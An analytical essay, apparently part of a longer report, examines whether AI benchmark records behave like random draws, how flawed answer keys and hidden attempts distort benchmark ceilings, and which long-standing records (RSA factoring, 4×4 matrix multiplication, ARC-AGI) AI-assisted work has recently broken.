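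In Einmahl and He's data, the 970th-fastest time was 10.09 seconds, only about 5 per cent slower than the estimated limit. Among these times, each further gain in speed becomes harder, as expected near a ceiling. Survival beyond 110 shows no such pattern, since the chance of living another year does not appreciably decline over the ages with enough data to measure it. Nearly all of those data come from ages at least nine years below Calment's, because about nine in ten people who reach 110 die before 113.

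A ceiling can exist without being detected. Vijg was surely right that mechanics limits how far a person can jump. But when Gruisen analysed the outdoor personal bests of 804 male long jumpers, the estimate of ξ was −0.03, too close to zero to establish a limit. Indoor jumps did indicate one. Gruisen suggested that wind might have distorted the outdoor distances. If so, even hundreds of good jumps could fail to reveal the limit.

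## Do AI benchmark records behave like repeated random draws?

A sprinter's attempt at the 100 metres record is one race, and officials time every race that could count. AI benchmarks have no such natural unit. Before a company publishes one score, it may have trained many versions of the model and tested several of them on the same benchmark. Any calculation that uses the number of attempts depends on whether that score counts as one attempt or many.

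### What counts as an attempt

An attempt could be a new model, a leaderboard submission, a training run or a single sampled answer, and the number of attempts can differ by orders of magnitude depending on which is counted. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy in the shortest time on eight processors. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The contest's history lists only submissions that beat the previous best time, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

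Prime Intellect, an AI company, did count its tries on a track of the contest where the aim is to use the fewest training steps. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents working on the problem for two weeks. They made about 10,000 training runs, and the better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. Under the i.i.d. rule, the chance that the next attempt sets a record depends on what counts as an attempt. It is about 1 in 10,000 if each run counts as one, but 1 in 3 if all of an agent's work counts as one, because there were only two agents.

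One agent sometimes stopped runs before the training schedule had finished. These runs could not set a record, so not all of the 10,000 runs count as attempts at one.

A sampled answer can count as an attempt at a record if every answer is scored and the best is kept. *The Little Scientist* (2026) scored 197 programs that a language model had each written in one go. If a more elaborate procedure were no better than this, its next program would have a 1 in 198 chance of beating all of them. One program from such a procedure beat them, scoring 0.882 against their best of 0.876. But two others from the same procedure scored far lower, and the chance that at least one of three would beat all 197 by luck is 3 in 200. That is still fairly strong evidence that the procedure is better, provided that the researchers did not try many others.

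Models are the right unit to count for predicting whether the next model will set a record, but estimating what present methods could achieve requires counting all the runs.

### Attempts that nobody publishes

Hidden attempts distort the calculation only when the number behind each published score changes over time. If every score is the best of ten tries, n and m in the n/(n + m) rule are both ten times too small, and the errors cancel. But suppose a benchmark's first 20 scores each came from one try, and the next 20 were each the best of 27. Based on the published scores alone, the record from the first 20 would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 20. It actually faced 540 later attempts, so its chance was 20/560, or less than 4 per cent.

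The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site let some companies do this and publish only the score they preferred.

Choosing the best of several scores also favors lucky ones. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If 27 equally good variants had errors of that size, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. A later, slightly better model could then fail to take the record because luck had raised the earlier model's score.

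We can therefore misjudge an old benchmark record in two opposite directions. It may have survived far more attempts than we can see, which makes it less likely that the record is old because there were too few attempts. Or it may be a lucky measurement, in which case its survival is weaker evidence of how good later models are.

Few benchmarks have a long series of published results. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a collection of 8,858 task-dataset pairs, of which only 1,106 have results from ten or more models. Ten i.i.d. attempts produce about three records on average, too few to show a pattern in any one benchmark. To study benchmark records, researchers have to pool many series or find a similar activity with longer ones.

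### Records in speedrunning and machine learning

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied records in both fields. Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and a public website keeps their records. From the 100 most popular games on the site, Erdil and Sevilla kept every category (a game played under a particular set of rules) with at least 50 records, which gave them 1,731 records in 25 categories. For AI, they collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021, with at most 13 improvements per benchmark.

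They mainly studied how large each improvement was. If R_t is the t-th record time in a category, their model is

log[log(R_t / R_{t+1})] = α + β log t + noise.

The inner logarithm measures the relative improvement from one record to the next. Without noise, this improvement equals e^α × t^β, so it shrinks as a power of t, the number of records so far. Each category has its own α and β, which in the model vary around a common average, so the estimates for a short series also draw on data from the others.

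Benchmark scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so Erdil and Sevilla used a different scale for them. They converted each score to an error rate p and measured improvements in log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of an error. On this scale, cutting errors from 2 to 1 per cent is nearly as large a step as cutting them from 20 to 10 per cent. In the fitted model, a typical first improvement would reduce an error rate of 20 per cent to about 17 per cent, while a typical tenth improvement would reduce the same rate only to about 19 per cent.

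To test the model, they held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size from the earlier ones. The model's predictions missed by 10.6 per cent on average, compared with 16.9 per cent for a forecast of no change. On a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, the model's error was 16.9 per cent and the no-change forecast's was 24.0 per cent.

However, the no-change forecast was easy to beat. Every case in the test was an improvement that had already happened, so a forecast of no change was bound to be wrong all 254 times. Erdil and Sevilla ran a fairer test on speedruns, where they also modelled the dates of records and forecast the record eight weeks ahead, whether or not anyone would break it in that time. The error was 3.2 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for the no-change forecast. The gain was smaller, but it shows that the pattern has some predictive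 value.

The predictions are imprecise for any single record. Roughly 95 per cent of improvements fall within about a 50-fold range, and about one in 50 is more than seven times the typical size, so sudden jumps are rare but possible. An earlier survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), also found widely varying patterns, with some large gains clustered around 2018 and 2019.

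### What the exponent says about a limit

The exponent β determines whether the improvements add up to a finite total. If β is below −1, they do, and speedrun times approach a positive limit however many records follow. If β is −1 or above, the total grows without limit, and under the formula, times eventually reach zero. At β = −1, the improvements shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the same series whose sum gives the expected number of i.i.d. records.

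| Fitted to | Average exponent | Tenth improvement relative to the first | Does the formula imply a limit above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | −0.57 | 27% | No |
| Speedruns, first 50 records | −0.93 | 12% | No |
| Speedruns, first 10 records | −1.30 | 5% | Yes |

Erdil and Sevilla could not tell whether speedrun records had a limit, because the average exponent was too close to −1, with a 95 per cent range of −1.01 to −0.86. For machine-learning benchmarks, they estimated an exponent of about −0.5 and saw no sign of a limit. They inferred that error rates on these benchmarks were generally far from the lowest possible.

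That inference is weak, because speedruns have a limit above zero, yet the fit to 50 records gives an exponent that would eventually take the times to zero. A limit can exist without affecting the trend in the records so far. Since the exponent does not reflect the limit we know speedruns have, it cannot rule one out for benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla themselves suspected that most benchmarks had a lowest possible error rate above zero, and expected progress to slow near it.

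The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. An analyst with only the first ten records in each category would have estimated an exponent of −1.30, with the entire 95 per cent range below −1, and could have concluded that times were converging. Adding the next 40 records raised the estimate above −1. Benchmark series also have only about ten records, so their estimated exponent might change with more data too.

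The exponent also depends on how contributors divide their work into submissions, because t counts records, not months or attempts. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, found that 36 of 92 records in the NanoGPT speedrun combined two or more changes, which the contributors might have submitted separately. In a contest to improve a mathematical bound, one contributor set five records in a row, each by the smallest amount that the scoreboard displays. Merging those five into one would leave the final bound the same but change the number of records and the sizes of the steps.

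### Why the timing rules out a constant stream of i.i.d. attempts

A simple theory of benchmark progress is that researchers keep drawing ideas from the same distribution and publish one whenever it beats the best so far. The sizes of the improvements are consistent with this theory, since Erdil and Sevilla showed that a suitable distribution of attempts can reproduce their power law. For β = −1, that distribution is closely related to the Gumbel distribution. They rejected the theory because of the dates on which the improvements occurred.

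When draws are independent and identically distributed, the gaps between records typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time, as Glick's median waits show. The long-run factor is e, because a record set at attempt n has a 1/x chance of still standing at attempt xn, so the natural logarithm of the ratio of the next record's attempt number to the current one's averages 1. If people make attempts at a constant rate, the gaps in years must typically grow by the same factor.

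Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records in both speedrunning and machine learning stayed roughly constant or grew slowly, unlike the gaps that i.i.d. attempts would produce. They thought the difference was too obvious to need a statistical test, and a rough calculation supports them. An i.i.d. series needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce 50 records on average. That would take more than 11,000 years even if everyone on Earth finished a run of the same game every second.

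The speedrun study included only categories with at least 50 records, so it leaves out games where new records stopped early. Its sample therefore can't show how often progress stops, and it probably makes steady gaps between records look more common than they are. But this selection doesn't explain why the included categories depart from the theory of repeated random draws, because such draws would almost never produce 50 records in one series.

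The theory can still hold if the number of attempts grows fast enough. Erdil and Sevilla discuss a version by the economist Charles Jones, in which each attempt is a combination of known ideas. N ideas have 2^N possible combinations, so each new idea doubles the number of attempts available. If the rate at which people try them grows in proportion to that number, the average time between records approaches a constant.

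Erdil and Sevilla objected that such a theory can fit any series. An analyst who is free to choose the number of attempts in each month can match any set of record dates by assuming many attempts before each record and few in the quiet periods. If the analyst can also choose the shape of the tail, they can match the size of every improvement. Such a fit is no evidence that the attempts were random draws, and it cannot predict the next record without another assumption about future attempts.

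The objection no longer applies when someone has counted the attempts independently. Medford and Vaupel's model of lifespan records also allows the number of attempts to grow, but they took the growth rate from a list of verified deaths. The model could therefore have failed to match the number of records, but it matched. A similar test for AI would need logs of unsuccessful runs over several years. Prime Intellect's published logs cover only two weeks.

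### Newer evidence on the timing of records

More recent data make it look even less likely that AI models behave like a constant stream of i.i.d. attempts. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of model ability. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the index scores and release dates of about 150 models from December 2021 to December 2025. In order of release, 17 of them set a record. If the models were i.i.d. attempts, we would expect about 5.6 records, with a standard deviation of 2.

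Some of the 17 records are doubtful because the scores have margins of error. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only a third of a point, and the error range on its score was more than four points wide. But 14 records remain if each must beat the last one counted by at least one point.

It would take about 13 million i.i.d. attempts to produce 17 records on average. For hidden training runs to supply that many attempts, their number would have to multiply by about 2.7 with each record, or roughly nine-million-fold over the four years, so it is much more plausible that the models got better.

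The gaps between these records did not lengthen either. The two longest were consecutive and lasted nearly a year each, the first ending with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and the second with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. No later gap in the data reached four months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch AI's figures up to mid-2026, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

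GPT-4 held the record in Epoch AI's data for a year, but chance can easily produce a wait that long when there are few attempts. About a dozen models came before GPT-4, and around three dozen more failed to beat it. If all of these had been independent draws from the same distribution, a record set at that point would have lasted at least that long about a quarter of the time. Many of the three dozen were small models with little chance of beating GPT-4, so there were even fewer serious attempts. The wait was therefore weak evidence of a limit. Claude 3 Opus then broke the record, and 11 more records followed in the next 21 months.

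The NanoGPT speedrun gives a longer series on a single task. METR's history lists 20 records in the first eight months and 57 in the next 14. If attempts were i.i.d. and came at a constant rate, about one record would be expected in those 14 months. By August 2026, when Zanolini and Le's data end, there had been 92 records, and the time had fallen from 45 minutes to 40 seconds.

Most improvements were small, with a median of 1.2 per cent over the previous record, and five of the six above 20 per cent were among the first 12 records. But the improvements did not shrink as steadily as they would under a power law. Measured by the logarithm of the time, the first ten account for 43 per cent of all progress. A power law that matches that share would have an exponent of about −0.77 and leave 18 per cent for the last 41 improvements, but they contributed 27 per cent.

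A commenter on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* had thought this contest was saturated after a 15-fold improvement in about eight months, but the improvement has since reached 68-fold.

Speedrun contestants start from the current record's code and change it, so their attempts are not independent draws and more closely resemble the steps of a random walk. The pool of ideas isn't fixed either, because new tools arrive from outside. According to METR, one record cut the time by adopting a newly released software library for the part of the model that relates words to one another, for a gain of about 30 per cent. Prime Intellect's agents also depended on other people's work. They could not improve on the baseline when their instructions required original ideas, and they did better after studying recent human entries. One new idea from somebody else might have helped more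 than thousands of extra runs with the same ideas.

### Were benchmarks far from saturation?

Erdil and Sevilla concluded from 2021 data that benchmarks were far from saturation, but many have since become saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 highly saturated, mainly because the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

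Despite these findings, Erdil and Sevilla's earlier reading may still have been right when they made it. Scores on a benchmark can be far from their limit in 2021 and close to it by 2026 if models improve quickly, and an exponent well above −1 implies that large improvements were still to come. The sets of benchmarks also differ, and Akhtar and colleagues measure how close the leading models are to one another, not how far they are from the lowest possible error. But because the steps in Erdil and Sevilla's model count records rather than time, it could not predict how soon scores on a benchmark would approach their limit.

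To follow progress beyond the life of any one test, Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They assumed that a model with ability C scores

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both tests and show which was harder. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty.

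On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit assumes nothing about how ability changes with time, so the steady rise isn't built into the method. Scores on individual benchmarks were approaching their maximum throughout this period, but the combined measure shows no matching slowdown.

Ho and colleagues also found that progress had sped up, from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards. This is less certain than their finding that progress continued, which requires only a rising trend, not a steeper one. When they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

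A common scale reduces each model to one number, although some models are better at programming and others at interpreting images. It can measure further progress only while there are tests that the best models have not yet mastered. It also has no maximum score, so it cannot be used to locate a possible limit. The sign that AI was approaching a limit would be that new models stopped gaining on benchmarks that still had plenty of unsolved tasks.

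## When a benchmark score stops rising, has the model or the test reached its limit?

Some benchmark tasks stay unsolved, however good the model, because the tasks or their grading are flawed. The official answer may be wrong, or the question may have two right answers when the key accepts only one. The grading program can also make mistakes. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but marks "$4.00" as wrong. Such flaws lower the highest score a model can earn by skill, so scores may level off while the models keep improving.

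Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 60 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 94 per cent. A model can score higher only by matching some of the key's wrong answers, either by luck or because it has had access to the key. Other flaws lower the score less. If the 60 questions each had two right answers and the key accepted only one, a perfect model would match the key on about half of them and score about 97 per cent.

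### What audits have found

MMLU is a popular benchmark with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49 per cent of all the questions have errors, which is close to the invented example, but the errors are unevenly spread. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, and about 30 had a wrong answer marked as correct. The official answer to one question about preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa.

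Ten leading models from five developers all scored between 55 and 60 per cent on the virology questions, but between 86 and 93 per cent on the 43 questions that were sound. Someone who saw only the first set of scores could wrongly conclude that language models had reached a limit in virology.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real programming problems reported in open-source projects, and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 existing tasks and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious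 flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). Many of the hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name.

Those 82 tasks are 16 per cent of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10 per cent error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated earlier. If no model could pass them, the ceiling would be about 84 per cent, just above the record at the time.

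But six weeks later, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9 per cent for its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's report. The model failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 flawed ones. A model can guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. OpenAI had already found that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned the required detail, which was also in the software's public release notes. Claude Mythos Preview's gains remained after Anthropic filtered out tasks the model might have memorised, so memory probably doesn't explain all of them.

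OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. The company estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best score was already 80.3 per cent, higher than the 70 per cent that would be the maximum if models failed every broken task. This is partly because some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that they pass incomplete fixes. The share of tasks an audit finds broken is therefore only a rough guide to the highest possible score.

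Estimates of a benchmark's error rate can also be far too low. Epoch AI first estimated that 7 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the company corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

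The errors had affected an earlier estimate of what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that 57 per cent of the problems in the three easier tiers had been solved at least once by any model. It guessed that unlimited further attempts would raise this to at most 70 per cent, and allowed for errors in 10 per cent of problems. The later revision changed or removed 43 per cent of the problems in those tiers. Some problems that seemed too hard for the models of 2025 may have been unsolvable by any model because of these errors.

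### Limits on time and tools

Even a well-designed task can be impossible under a test's rules, such as its time limit. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Claude Mythos Preview scored 82 per cent under the standard time limits. It scored 92.1 per cent when Anthropic extended the limits to about four hours and used a version of the test with some tasks corrected. Because Anthropic changed both at once, the scores don't show how much of the ten-point gain came from the extra time.

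A model's score also depends on its tools. In Epoch AI's count of solved FrontierMath problems, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model had. It was the only model in the count that could search the web, which probably helped with problems that depend on obscure results.

Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 ten times its usual allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Its score rose from 25 to 29 per cent. However, GPT-5 had exceeded the smaller allowance on only 3 per cent of problems, so running out of tokens cannot explain the whole gain. Some of it may have been ordinary variation between runs.

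### Why percentages flatten near the top

Even on a flawless test, equal gains in ability add fewer points as the score approaches 100 per cent. This is easier to see in the odds of a correct answer, which are 1 to 1 at a score of 50 per cent, 4 to 1 at 80 per cent, 9 to 1 at 90 per cent and 99 to 1 at 99 per cent. Going from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by 4, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies them by 11. In **log-odds**, the natural logarithm of the odds, the first gain is 1.39 and the second is 2.40.

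When a success rate is already high, a small further gain can matter a lot in practice. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently, raising the success rate per step from 50 to 80 per cent raises the chance of finishing from 0.1 to 11 per cent. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of finishing from 35 to 90 per cent.

Log-odds are also the scale of the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams. It is Ho and colleagues' formula with a = 1, applied to single tasks:

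ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − z

Here p is the chance of success, θ is ability and z is difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show that this formula follows if a model's total score captures everything its answers reveal about its ability. That is a strong assumption, since two models with the same total may be good at different things. If it holds and all tasks are equally difficult, scores rise like this:

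| Ability minus difficulty | Score on a sound test | Score if 6% of tasks are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 93.4% |

Ability grows by the same amount from each row to the next. On a sound test of 500 tasks, the first step adds about 115 correct solutions and the last adds five or six. A plot of the percentages would seem to show progress stopping.

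Converting scores to log-odds removes the flattening only if we know the test's ceiling. Suppose a model scores 93 per cent. If the ceiling is 94 per cent, the model has solved 98.9 per cent of the sound tasks, which is 4.5 in log-odds. If the ceiling is 96 per cent, it has solved 96.9 per cent of them, or 3.4. The two-point uncertainty about the ceiling therefore changes the estimate of ability by as much as the difference between scoring 50 and 75 per cent on a sound test. Near the top, the estimate depends heavily on how well the answer key has been audited.

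### When developers stop reporting a test

A benchmark record can also stop rising because nobody is trying to beat it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores when it published its audit. If every developer had done the same, the record would still be 80.9 per cent and might now look like a ceiling. Anthropic kept using the test, and the record rose by 13 points.

Older tests get fewer new attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has sections on SWE-bench Verified and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It has no section on the English version of MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K or the early programming test HumanEval. A leaderboard for one of these older tests may show a years-old record even though current models would match or beat it. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards go without regular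 updates and leave out new models, and that developers may report results selectively.

### Signs that the test is the limit

The first thing to look for is several unrelated models tying at one score, as they did in virology. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3 per cent, a difference of about two questions. A research group at NYU concluded in 2024 that some of the questions probably contain mistakes. A handful of faulty ones would be enough to keep both models below 100 per cent.

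Ties can also mean that the models share a limit, since developers use similar methods and data. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable, and saturated only if those models also score near the test's ceiling. But they rarely know the true ceiling, so they use the best observed score instead. Their saturation index can therefore be high even when all the top models score poorly.

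The index also depends on how precise the scores are assumed to be. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so a 198-question test counts as having about 14. If the best model scored 96 per cent on that test and the fifth-best 94, the index would be 0.94 out of 1, which counts as very high saturation. Counting all 198 questions would give 0.43, which is moderate. When they counted every question, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking of benchmarks changed little. Their figure of 29 highly saturated benchmarks out of 60 is therefore less reliable than their finding that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others.

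We can learn more from which tasks the models fail. Suppose two models each fail 30 tasks out of 500. They would have about two failures in common if the failures were unrelated, and all 30 if 30 tasks were impossible. Models can also fail the same tasks because those tasks are hard, so overlap alone doesn't prove that the tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that 140 of the 165 FrontierMath problems that any model had solved were solved in at least two separate groups of runs, and concluded that models from different developers have similar skills. If strong models independently agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key is worth rechecking.

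Truong and colleagues automated part of this search. On a sound question, models with high total scores should do better than models with low ones. Where they do worse, the strong models may be giving a right answer that the answer key marks wrong. The researchers used this and related patterns to flag questions in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84 per cent of those they reviewed. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which flags questions by a related method, also treats a flag as a reason to review a question, not as proof that it is flawed. Such methods don't work when every model fails a task, which is the most important case for judging a ceiling, because strong and weak models then show no difference to analyse. Somebody has to examine the task itself.

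Harder tests of the same skill can help show whether models are still improving. Around the time that progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Broken tasks make the level of those scores unreliable, but the tasks were broken throughout, so they can't easily explain the rise unless newer models had seen the solutions. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that models that looked close on public leaderboards were far apart on DeepSWE, a newer test with 113 programming tasks, which suggests that their coding ability had not converged. GPT-5.5 scored 70 per cent, and its nearest competitor was 16 points behind.

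Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a small test on which a stall would suggest a limit in the models rather than in the test. Staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each one. The best models scored around 40 per cent, while people could apparently do the task in under half an hour. If new models from several developers still scored around 40 per cent, even with more time and better tools, bad answer keys would be an unlikely explanation.

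Some of the remaining errors on an old benchmark are also real failures by the model. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous ones. Leading models still failed some of the simple tasks that remained, including elementary mathematics problems. Label errors in the original tests had hidden these failures.

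## Which long-standing records have AI systems broken, and which still stand?

AI systems have broken several records that had stood for between one and 56 years. In hindsight, those records had stood for quite different reasons.

### Factoring RSA numbers

RSA is a widely used encryption method. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a factoring challenge. The largest one factored so far is a common guide to how long a secure key must be.

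That record reached 829 bits in February 2020, with the factoring of RSA-250, and stayed there for six and a half years. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the calculation took about 2,700 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years. SciTechDaily reported that the same team had set the previous record, 795 bits, a few months earlier. Before that, a 768-bit number had held the record for ten years.

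Between 2020 and 2026 hardly anyone seriously tried to beat the RSA-250 factoring record. Luck plays almost no part in factoring, because the standard algorithm, the number field sieve, succeeds with enough computing, and specialists can estimate how much in advance. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, estimated that the next number on the list, RSA-260, would take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250, or about a month on 100,000 processor cores. He called it "certainly feasible" in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* The record lasted mostly because nobody had paid for the computing, so the n/(n + m) rule is no use here.

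Specialists did not consider 829 bits a limit and, if anything, had expected faster progress. The team that factored a 768-bit number in 2009 thought it reasonable to expect an academic group to factor a 1,024-bit number within ten years. Seventeen years later, nobody has publicly done so.

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a summary of Lu's own account, he used the number field sieve and an existing open-source program. Cognition's Devin agents helped him move the heavy calculations to graphics processors (GPUs) and tune them. The work took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000. Lu estimated that the most expensive stage cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best previously known technique.

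Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that he used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. Neither record needed a new algorithm. The agents made such attempts much easier for two people who had access to large computing clusters.

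### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual entries. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. These totals exclude additions because multiplications take up most of the computing time when the entries are themselves large matrices.

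In ordinary arithmetic, the record of 49 multiplications for multiplying two 4×4 matrices stood for 56 years. Nobody knows how many times people tried to beat it. Mathematicians worked by hand and later used computer searches that each examined huge numbers of candidates, so the count could be a few dozen or many billions, depending on whether each search or each candidate counts as an attempt. One of those searches was AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that in 2022 needed only 47 multiplications in F₂, the arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched 49.

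The case that 49 was the minimum was never strong. The best general proof, which Markus Bläser published in 2003, ruled out only algorithms with fewer than 34 multiplications. Despite its age, the record was still 15 above that proven lower bound.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Here, that program searched for matrix algorithms. The algorithm it found needed complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, but *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed that requirement within weeks.

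The record also covers only algorithms that work when the order of multiplying entries matters, a condition that people often leave out. If the entries are plain numbers, so that a × b equals b × a, an algorithm that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs only 46 multiplications. It fails when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order matters, so it cannot be applied repeatedly as Strassen's can. Without that condition, the claim that nobody had multiplied 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications would have been wrong for most of those 56 years.

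### The first ARC-AGI benchmark

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find many of these puzzles easy. The best program in a 2020 contest solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and by early 2024 the record was about 34 per cent.

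The 2020 contest drew 913 teams, and a new contest in 2024 drew 1,430 teams with 17,789 entries. But contest entries had to run on modest hardware without internet access, which excluded the largest language models, and the big AI companies paid the test little attention for years. The record also understated what the entries could solve, because the 2020 programs together solved 49 per cent of the puzzles, more than twice as many as the best one solved alone.

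When Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the 2024 contest, they argued that progress towards general intelligence had stalled and that larger language models would not restart it. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best model, solved about 5 per cent of the puzzles when asked directly. Within days, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research raised GPT-4o's score on a public set of puzzles to about 50 per cent. He had the model write around 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples.

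In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. The extra samples added about 0.8 in log-odds, whereas going from GPT-4o's direct answers to o3's six samples added about 4.1. Most of the gain therefore came from the model and the way it worked on each puzzle. Some of it may have come from training on many of the public ARC-AGI puzzles.

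Chollet called the result a surprising jump and wrote that GPT-4 could not have achieved it with more computing power. He is probably right when the model answers directly, but Greenblatt's experiment makes this less clear for GPT-4o with a good search procedure. The contest's founders were right that a new method was needed, but it arrived six months after they said progress had stalled.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

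Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, lasted a much shorter time. It began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version.

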